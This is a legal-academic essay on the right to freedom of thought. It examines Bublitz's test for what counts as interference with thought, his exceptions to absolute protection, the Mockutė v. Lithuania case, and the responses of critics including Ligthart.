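Bublitz proposes a rough test, which a judge could apply as four questions:

1. Does the intervention have a substantial negative effect on the person's thoughts or thinking?
2. Does it undermine or bypass the person's control?
3. If it affects beliefs, does it treat the person as a rational believer, who forms beliefs from evidence, other beliefs and rational standards, or does it exploit a weakness?
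4. If the answers so far point to an interference, is the person who intervenes exercising an important right that brings with it some permission to affect other people's thoughts?

The requirement of a substantial effect excludes most of what people see and hear each day. A drug that weakens attention would meet this requirement, but a noise that makes someone lose their train of thought would not, because thoughts are fleeting and often disappear when attention shifts. Bublitz warns that people are poor judges of what influences them, so a court could not rely only on whether the complainant felt affected.

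People have more control over some influences than others. A reader can put down a book, while a driver has less control over a billboard at the edge of their vision. If people keep enough control over an intervention and its effects, it does not interfere with thought. Spiking someone's drink with a drug that substantially impairs thinking clearly does interfere, because the victim has almost no control over the effect and whoever spiked the drink was not exercising any right that could excuse it.

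A person's lack of control over an influence is not enough to make it an interference. For example, someone who understands a sound proof cannot choose to go on disbelieving its conclusion. But their own capacity to form beliefs brought about the change, and the person who presented the proof treated them as a rational believer. The proof is therefore not an interference, even if its conclusion is unwelcome. In Bublitz's example, parents who deceive themselves about their child's bad character cannot invoke freedom of thought against someone who makes them face the facts.

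Treating people as rational believers means not exploiting or worsening the weaknesses in how they form beliefs, though there may be no duty to correct those weaknesses. It does not assume that people are usually rational. Bublitz regards this as a default rule that does not bind artists, chefs or lovers. He does not think false information alone breaks the rule, because people can check what they hear against their other beliefs. Systematic disinformation may be different, since it erodes the true beliefs that people need for checking. This view seems too generous to liars, because a single lie that the victim cannot check also prevents them from forming a belief on good evidence.

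The last question concerns free expression, where Bublitz distinguishes the act of speaking from its effects. Speakers have a right to speak, but no claim that anyone should listen or be convinced. Speech inevitably affects those who hear it, just as a new house affects those who walk past, so the right to speak has to include some permission to affect others. Injecting someone with a drug is different, because the act is trivial apart from its effect on the other person. How far the permission for speech goes depends on how strong the effect is, how important the expression is, how much control the audience keeps and whether a milder means was available. Speakers should also avoid captive audiences where they can, and tell people about any special techniques they use.

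This brings back balancing, as Bublitz acknowledges. But the balancing is narrower than for an ordinary qualified right, because only the rights of the person who intervenes can excuse the intervention, not public order or morals. This would help governments little, since freedom of expression belongs to people and not to states. The right would therefore remain close to absolute against the state, while disputes between private speakers and their audiences would be much like disputes about any other right.

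### Four classes of intervention

Bublitz uses these criteria to sort interventions into four classes. Direct interventions act on the brain through drugs or stimulation, and indirect ones reach the mind through the senses.

| Class | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct brain intervention | Brain stimulation without consent | Regularly an interference |
| Indirect, not consciously processed | A subliminal image | An interference, depending on the circumstances |
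| Indirect, consciously processed | A repeated advertisement | May be permissible, depending on the circumstances |
| Communication that fully respects rationality | An argument from evidence | Permissible |

Many interventions fall between the classes, and harmless ones can add up to an interference. An hour's talk with a therapist is probably unproblematic, but a course of cognitive therapy that changes how a patient tends to think may be an interference unless the patient gives informed consent. Buildings and shop layouts also influence people, although Bublitz is unsure whether to call them interventions. His simple solution for shops is to tell customers how the layout steers them.

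The philosopher Neil Levy disputes that interventions should be judged by whether they are direct or indirect. Bublitz replies that the distinction does not assume that mind and brain are separate, since it concerns only the causal route by which an intervention works. He adds that the alternative, judging interventions by their effects alone, would ignore the special protection the law gives to expression. Ligthart and colleagues, including Bublitz, later wrote that this debate may prove crucial to deciding which interventions infringe the right.

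Bublitz's reply is reasonable, but it defends the relevance of free expression more than that of the causal route. A subliminal image is an indirect influence, yet it still bypasses control. Serving ordinary coffee to someone who asked for decaffeinated is a direct intervention, but its effect would normally be too small to matter. Judges can decide both cases by the test without distinguishing direct from indirect influences. Levy's objection therefore does little to weaken the theory, as long as judges use the four classes as a rule of thumb and decide cases by the test.

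### Advertising and online influence

Advertising is much harder to judge than a spiked drink. Bublitz considers an advertiser who just repeats a message. Psychologists have found that repeated exposure makes people view a stimulus more favourably, and Bublitz writes that repetition also makes a message more believable. Since hearing a claim again gives people no further reason to believe it, the advertiser exploits a weakness and does not treat the audience as rational believers. Bublitz doubts that the advertiser's aim is important enough to justify this. He concludes that the advertisement is an interference if its effects are severe enough, and he has similar concerns about advertisements designed so that people process them only superficially.

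Whether an influence interferes with thought depends almost entirely on how severe its effects are, and Bublitz does not say how a court should measure severity. A single advertisement will rarely have much effect, but repeated exposure to a campaign over years might. Microtargeted advertising plays on the desires and weaknesses of individual recipients. Ligthart and colleagues describe it as using technology to add precision to forms of influence that are "by themselves often ineffective and trivial". They think the law has to distinguish permissible from undue influence, but that it may be better to do so context by context than at the level of human rights.

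Bublitz prefers to leave most online advertising and misuse of data to ordinary legislation. He worries that calling too much of it a human rights violation would make human rights law less coherent and persuasive. In his view, human rights set only the outer limits, and legislatures should regulate the large area within them. But he suspects that national laws, including those on advertising, systematically underestimate manipulation that involves no coercion.

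A further obstacle is that most advertisers are private companies. Bublitz leaves open whether Article 18 binds private actors directly or only through a state's duty to protect people from them. If it binds them only through the state's duty, someone manipulated by a company would have to complain that the state failed to regulate the company. The Human Rights Committee has said in general terms that states must also protect people's Covenant rights against private persons and entities, but it has not worked out what this means for advertising.

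In *The Right to Construct Yourself and Your Identity*, Yildirim-Vranckaert (2024) argues that freedom of thought protects people from modern propaganda and other manipulation only on paper, because the right is too abstract and its drafting history gives no guidance on techniques such as microtargeting. She calls the legal framework "neither future-proof nor efficient in practice". She also criticises lawmakers for concentrating on groups they consider vulnerable, since everyone has weaknesses that someone with a detailed enough profile of them could exploit.

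Bublitz's test answers part of this complaint. It offers the definition of manipulation that Yildirim-Vranckaert finds missing, and it can protect anyone because it depends on how the influencer treats the person. But she wants the human right itself to counter these techniques, while Bublitz expects ordinary legislation to provide most of the protection. The evidence she presents does not settle which of them is right. Much of it links social media use to poor mental health, and she acknowledges that this research is early and correlational. Even if social media causes the harm, that would not show that microtargeting changes beliefs strongly enough to violate an absolute right.

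### A threshold of seriousness

In Volume 2, Bublitz proposes a threshold that would require "interferences of some intensity or gravity", as Ligthart quotes him. A court would consider the importance of the thought, the nature of the interference and how intrusive the means were. Severity matters more here than in the 2021 test, which required a substantial effect but depended mainly on the questions about control and rational belief.

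Ligthart welcomes the idea but points out that someone still has to say which interferences are serious enough. He suggests learning from Article 3 ECHR, the absolute ban on torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, which applies only to treatment that reaches a minimum level of severity. This threshold is relative, because the Court looks at all the circumstances, including the physical and mental effects of the treatment, how it was carried out, the victim's age, sex and health, and whether it took place in an atmosphere of heightened tension. Less serious treatment may still come under the right to respect for private life, which is qualified.

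Ligthart and his co-author Van de Pol have adapted these considerations to freedom of thought. They propose three factors:

1. the mental impact of the interference and the methods used to produce it;
2. the vulnerability of the victim;
3. the context.

These factors would help explain the cases. Kang's long isolation made him vulnerable, and the prison used it to pressure him over his political opinions. The airmen in *Larissis* experienced milder pressure, but it came from superiors they could not easily avoid. An ordinary repeated advertisement would probably not count as interference, though one aimed at a child in distress might.

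Ligthart calls the proposal exploratory, and it has two weaknesses. Courts have hardly any decisions on freedom of thought to compare new cases with, whereas judges have applied the Article 3 threshold many times. The word "context" is also risky in the definition of an absolute right. It helps measure an interference's effect on the victim if it covers only the victim's situation, such as being in prison or under military command. But if it also covers the state's reasons for interfering, a government could argue that a good enough purpose made the interference less serious, and the right would no longer be absolute.

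## Deciding whether an interference can ever be allowed

If freedom of thought is an absolute right, a judge who finds that someone has interfered with it has nothing more to decide. In 2021 Bublitz accepted that Article 18 works this way in existing law. But he doubted that the right could remain wholly absolute, and wrote that its absolute nature "needs reconsideration".

His doubt comes from how courts behave. If a court finds that a practice violated an absolute right in one sympathetic case, the ruling could outlaw the whole practice, including uses that most people think necessary. Bublitz believes that judges therefore avoid the right altogether, which he calls the "tragedy of absolute rights."

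### Mockutė v. Lithuania

Bublitz's main example is *Mockutė v. Lithuania* (2018), a case decided by the European Court of Human Rights. Neringa Mockutė, a lawyer at Lithuania's Ministry of Economy, had received psychiatric treatment several times since 1992. In February 2003 she began meditating at the Ojas Meditation Centre in Vilnius, which belongs to the Osho religious movement. On 7 May she ran out of her office, left her car unlocked in the middle of the street, undressed at home and screamed on her balcony. Relatives called an ambulance, which took her by force to Vilnius Psychiatric Hospital. Staff restrained her three times that night and gave her antipsychotic drugs against her will. The hospital kept her for 52 days.

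The doctors diagnosed a transitory psychotic disorder and suspected that the meditation group had contributed to it. They used "psycho-correction", a method the judgment does not describe in detail, to make her more critical of both her psychotic behaviour and the centre. She became critical of her behaviour and promised to continue treatment as an outpatient, but she did not become critical of the centre, telling the doctors that it was "a personal matter". She later said that they had mocked her meditation, urged her to follow Catholicism and threatened that, if she refused treatment in writing, they would give her a diagnosis that could keep her from getting a job.

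Mockutė sued the hospital. The Lithuanian courts agreed that it had held her unlawfully from 8 May, because it had never asked for the court order that the law required after two days. The Vilnius Regional Court also found that the hospital had breached her religious freedom by trying to change her attitude to her religion, but the Court of Appeal held that encouraging a critical attitude did not breach it.

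The European Court of Human Rights found by five votes to two that Lithuania had violated Article 9 ECHR. The majority accepted that the hospital had pressured Mockutė to change her beliefs and stop practising them. They wrote that this pressure breached Article 9 unless it had a basis in law, served a legitimate aim and was necessary, by the standards of a democratic society, to achieve that aim. The pressure failed the first requirement because the hospital had detained her unlawfully for all but the first day. The majority also relied on Lithuania's Constitution, under which the state cannot regulate a person's faith until the person acts on it. They found nothing in Lithuanian law that let psychiatrists "correct" a patient's beliefs when there was no clear and imminent risk of dangerous acts, although psychiatrists might need to discuss religion with a patient.

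Judges Ganna Yudkivska and Carlo Ranzoni dissented because they saw no interference. They would have accepted the Court of Appeal's finding that nobody had stopped Mockutė from practising her religion, and they thought the evidence of pressure fell short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. In their view, the psychiatrists wanted her to reflect on her mind and behaviour, as psychiatric treatment normally requires. They argued that any possible cause of an illness needs discussion, whether it lies in a patient's work, hobbies or beliefs. They added that the lawfulness of her detention was not a question for Article 9.

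Bublitz finds the majority's reasoning remarkable because pressure to change a belief affects the *forum internum*, where the right is absolute, yet the Court examined justifications and never used the term. He suspects that the Court wanted to avoid a precedent. If it had found a violation of the *forum internum*, it would have seriously undermined the legal basis of all coercive psychiatry. By relying on a Lithuanian provision, it could rule in Mockutė's favour without deciding anything for other countries. He sees a similar evasion in *Riera Blume v. Spain* (1999), where the applicants had been detained in a hotel for "deprogramming" from a sect. The Court held that Spain had violated their right to liberty and did not rule on Article 9.

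His account of *Mockutė* makes the Court's reasoning look stranger than it was. He writes that the Court first concluded that the interference contravened Article 9 and only then looked for a justification, but the Court said that it contravened Article 9 "unless" it was justified. He also leaves out the Court's first ground, which was that the detention was unlawful. Judges often decide a case on the simplest sufficient ground. The hospital had ignored the law on detention, so the Court had such a ground and may have had no need to evade anything.

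In *Mockutė*, however, the Court found pressure to change beliefs as well as pressure to stop practising them, and it applied the same test to both. Its remark about dangerous acts even leaves open whether psychiatrists could "correct" a patient's beliefs if the risk were great enough, which an absolute right would forbid. The case is therefore good evidence that the Court has not worked out how to protect the inner side of the right, but weaker evidence that judges are deliberately avoiding it.

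### When interference might make thought freer

*Mockutė* also shows how forced treatment can bring two aspects of freedom of thought into conflict. People want to be free from interference, but they also want to be able to think, which includes considering alternatives and responding to evidence. Bublitz suggests that the hospital interfered with Mockutė's thoughts but may also have made her freer to think, because she came to understand her condition.

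He concludes that a ban without any exceptions "is not persuasive", because free thought depends on abilities that other people may have to create or restore. An exception for this purpose would serve the same value as the right itself, rather than a competing interest such as public order. Bublitz compares it to what Loukis Loucaides, a former judge of the European Court, called "inherent limitations". Assuming that paternalism is sometimes justifiable, he suggests that an interference might be permissible if it meets seven conditions:

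1. The person is not competent to decide about the intervention.
2. The intervention aims to improve the person's freedom to think, by relieving substantial deficits in thinking or in forming rational beliefs.
3. It is in the person's best (medical) interest.
4. There are no less invasive means.
5. The benefits outweigh the setbacks, all things considered.
6. The intervention does not primarily pursue other government goals.
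7. It does not seek to instil moral, political or other values, and strives to be neutral about content.

Since the intervention has to serve the person's own interest, a court would mainly weigh what that person gains against what they lose. It could not approve an intervention just because society would benefit. This weighing therefore seems to differ from the balancing that an absolute right rules out, although it resembles it.

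#### Acute psychosis

The exception fits acute psychosis best. A patient in this state may be unable to make decisions about treatment, and medication may restore that ability. Stenlund (2021) notes that mental health laws and ethical guidelines already accept the involuntary use of mind-altering medication. According to Stenlund, some patients experience psychosis as a "foreign entity" that has seized them. Treatment may feel to them like the end of an interference.

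But current practice goes well beyond this case. Ligthart and colleagues point out that many countries allow doctors to medicate aggressive patients by force to protect others. The Netherlands permits compulsory treatment at home to prevent a decline in someone's social functioning. Under Bublitz's conditions, doctors could not treat a patient mainly to protect other people, or treat anyone who competently refuses. Ligthart and colleagues, who include Bublitz, acknowledge that limiting compulsory treatment to people without decision-making capacity might have a considerable impact.

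Bublitz thinks that the psychiatric measures in *Mockutė* may fall under the exception, apart from the attempts to address her religious beliefs, to which different rules may apply. It is doubtful that the exception covers most of her stay. Court-appointed experts concluded that she could not understand her actions on 7 May, but they did not say the same of the following weeks. The Court of Appeal found no evidence that her treatment was indispensable from 8 May. If she was competent to refuse, the exception could not apply, however much the treatment helped her.

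#### Compulsory schooling

Bublitz regards compulsory schooling as an interference too. Children have to attend, teachers have power over them, and grades reward them for thinking as the school expects. Young children are also not yet rational believers, so schools cannot treat them as such. He defends schooling because it gives children the knowledge, reasoning skills and curiosity that free thinking requires.

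The condition of neutrality is harder for schools to meet. Schools commonly teach children to value honesty, tolerance or their country, and many parents want them to. As they stand, the conditions justify a mathematics lesson more easily than a citizenship lesson. Bublitz says the conditions may need refinement for different settings.

#### Making a defendant fit for trial

Bublitz rejects the forcible use of thought-altering drugs to make a defendant fit to stand trial, the issue in the US Supreme Court case *Sell v. United States* (2003). The drugs may improve the defendant's thinking, but the state gives them in order to hold a trial, which is not in the defendant's best interest. He objects even more strongly to drugging prisoners to make them competent to be executed. He also rejects sedating people in prisons or care homes to make them easier to manage.

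The same drug could therefore be lawful for a patient in hospital and unlawful for a defendant awaiting trial. That distinction makes sense, but a court would have to establish the main purpose of an intervention. Many defendants who are unfit for trial are also ill, so the authorities could often claim to be treating an illness.

#### Magnetic stimulation without consent

When people update their beliefs, they tend to give too much weight to good news and too little to bad. In 2012, Tali Sharot and colleagues reported that they could remove this bias with a few pulses of transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses a magnetic field to affect the brain through the skull. Bublitz imagines someone applying these pulses to competent adults without their consent, and assumes the pulses have no side effects.

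Bublitz concludes that using the pulses this way would violate Article 18, even though they might make these people's beliefs more accurate and would not instil any particular values. The exception does not apply because competent adults can decide for themselves whether they want the treatment. Bublitz gives great weight to rational belief, but his theory does not permit imposing rationality on a competent person.

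### The witness's duty to remember

A witness has to testify accurately, which usually takes an effort to remember. Unlike most legal duties, this one seems to apply to the mental act itself, which conflicts with the ban on cognitive duties. Bublitz suggests that the duty may be an exception to absolute protection, because the interference is trivial and the public interest in finding out the facts is compelling.

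This exception differs from the one for psychosis because the witness is competent, and remembering serves the court rather than the witness's own freedom to think. The duty therefore does not meet several of the seven conditions. Bublitz is balancing a small burden against a public interest. If that is acceptable for testimony, a government could ask for other small interferences when it has a good enough reason.

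Ligthart and colleagues note that courts typically treat a witness's duty to disclose information as an issue of freedom of expression, which is a qualified right. This explains why a court may make a witness speak, but it does not address the effort of remembering. Bublitz later proposed a threshold of seriousness, which is a better solution because an ordinary request to recall an event would fall below it and need no exception.

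### The argument from social benefit

Some philosophers would allow interferences with thought for reasons unrelated to the freedom of the person affected. Bublitz says that Thomas Douglas, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that some interferences may be permissible if they are the most effective way to prevent crime, reform offenders or achieve another pressing goal. In one scenario, the only way to save the world from climate change is to change how people think about the long-term harms of their actions.

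Douglas (2014), in *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention*, compares medical treatment of offenders, which could infringe their right to bodily integrity, with confinement. He notes that many jurisdictions set the same threshold for forcibly treating dangerous people with severe mental disorders as for confining them. He also finds it hard to imagine cases in which the right to bodily integrity is clearly stronger than the right to move freely. If a threat to others can justify confining someone, it is then unclear why it could never justify medical treatment.

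Bublitz concedes that absolute protection becomes "arguable" in the extreme scenarios. But he does not think these scenarios should determine how lawyers interpret a right, because for any right that holds regardless of consequences, a philosopher can invent a case in which violating it would do more good. He cares more about whether a rule works in real life. A state can already use physical force, including imprisonment, to control what people do, and Bublitz thinks this is usually enough to achieve society's goals. He points out that the Human Rights Committee made a similar assumption when it wrote that suspending Article 18 "can never become necessary".

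This is a good answer to the climate scenario, but it makes absolute protection depend on facts that could change. If a brain intervention prevented reoffending far better than prison, a government could say that physical force was no longer enough. The answer also does not address Douglas's comparison, which is based on what states already do rather than on an imagined catastrophe.

Bublitz himself gives an example that is harder to dismiss, a hypothetical manipulative intervention that reduces racial or gender bias. Many people might want to make it mandatory to make society less discriminatory. He writes that anyone who defends an absolute right needs good reasons why these people are wrong, and that finding such reasons requires more debate about the foundations of the right. In 2021 he considered softening the absolute protection at its edges, or leaving minor cases to a qualified right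 to mental integrity.

### Implied limitations

Ligthart (2025) goes further in *Reconsidering the absolute nature of the right to freedom of thought*. He disputes that the right is completely absolute even in established law, and argues that it should not be, given how broadly scholars now understand it. He proposes a small number of implied limitations, which are unstated limits that interpreters read into a treaty. They would apply to some elements of the right and could never impair its "very essence".

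Like Bublitz's exception, Ligthart's proposal allows only limited departures from the rule. But an implied limitation need not promote the affected person's own freedom of thought, so it could accommodate a witness's duty more easily. It could also be justified by public interests that Bublitz's conditions exclude. How much protection remained would depend on what counts as the essence of the right. If the essence included only freedom from brainwashing, for example, almost everything else could be limited.

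*Enslaving Minds* (2025) objects that people generally regard manipulation as a wrong that can sometimes be justified, so an absolute ban on manipulating thoughts would also forbid justified manipulation. It calls absolute protection against such wrongs "conceptually untenable". Bublitz can avoid the contradiction by considering possible justifications before he calls an influence an interference, as his test does with free expression. But the more justifications he considers at that stage, the less it means to call the right absolute.

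### The 2026 lecture

Bublitz answered the critics in a lecture on 4 March 2026, which the York Centre for Public Policy and Law (2026) listed as *Defending the Absolute Nature of Freedom of Thought*. According to Nasseri's account, he discussed the counterexamples of coercive psychiatric treatment, parents' education of their children, witness testimony and hypothetical cases of interfering with someone's mind in self-defence.

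Bublitz began with the drafting history, using the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a principle without settling all its details or the reasons behind it. According to him, the drafters agreed that freedom of thought was absolute but left its exact application open, so later interpreters should keep the agreement and work out the details.

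This is a reasonable way to read an unfinished agreement, but it does not show how much the drafters meant to protect absolutely. They may have accepted an absolute right because they had only a few kinds of abuse in mind. A critic could then accept their agreement that the right is absolute and still reject the broad scope that Bublitz gives it.

Bublitz also argued that general principles of law operate in the background of every right. People have duties that go with lawful conduct, such as testifying in court. Fulfilling these duties may involve remembering, but not necessarily direct interference with the inner domain of thought. In 2021 he suggested that a witness's duty to testify might be an exception to the right, but on this basis he now suggests that it may not interfere with the right at all. The new view avoids balancing a witness's freedom against the public interest. However,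 he would need to say which background principles count, since a government could present almost any established duty as one.

His answer on psychiatry keeps the main idea of the 2021 exception. He again said that freedom of thought protects the conditions for rational and autonomous thinking as well as freedom from interference, and that treating severe psychosis may restore those conditions. In 2021 he called such treatment an interference that might be permissible if seven conditions were met. In the lecture he relied on a limit to the right's scope instead of an exception, saying that such treatment may not fall within the right's "absolute core".

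The result for a patient with severe psychosis may be the same, but the change could matter in court. A complainant normally has to show that a right applies, while a state has to justify interfering with it. Under the 2021 model, a hospital would have to show that it met every condition. If the treatment instead lies outside the absolute core, the patient might first have to prove that it falls within the core. Bublitz could prevent this by using the seven conditions to define where the core ends, but Nasseri does not report whether he would.

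Bublitz's overall position changes more clearly in the lecture. In 2021 he thought that absolute protection might have to be softened to make freedom of thought a living right. He now defends absolute protection and handles difficult cases by interpreting what it covers. This brings him closer to Ligthart than the titles of their works suggest, because an "absolute core" and an inviolable "essence" could protect much the same things. They still disagree about whether the law permits limitations on the right itself.

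Hengameh Saberi of Osgoode Hall Law School, who commented on the lecture, largely agreed with Bublitz's reading of the history and the law. But she questioned whether calling a right absolute necessarily protects what it is meant to safeguard. She observed that even norms with the highest status in international law run into difficulty when courts face several fundamental principles at once.

Her point applies to Bublitz's new position as much as to his old one. If courts avoided the right because it left them no flexibility, redefining its scope might give them the flexibility they need. But it might also give them a new way to avoid the right, by placing each difficult case outside the core.
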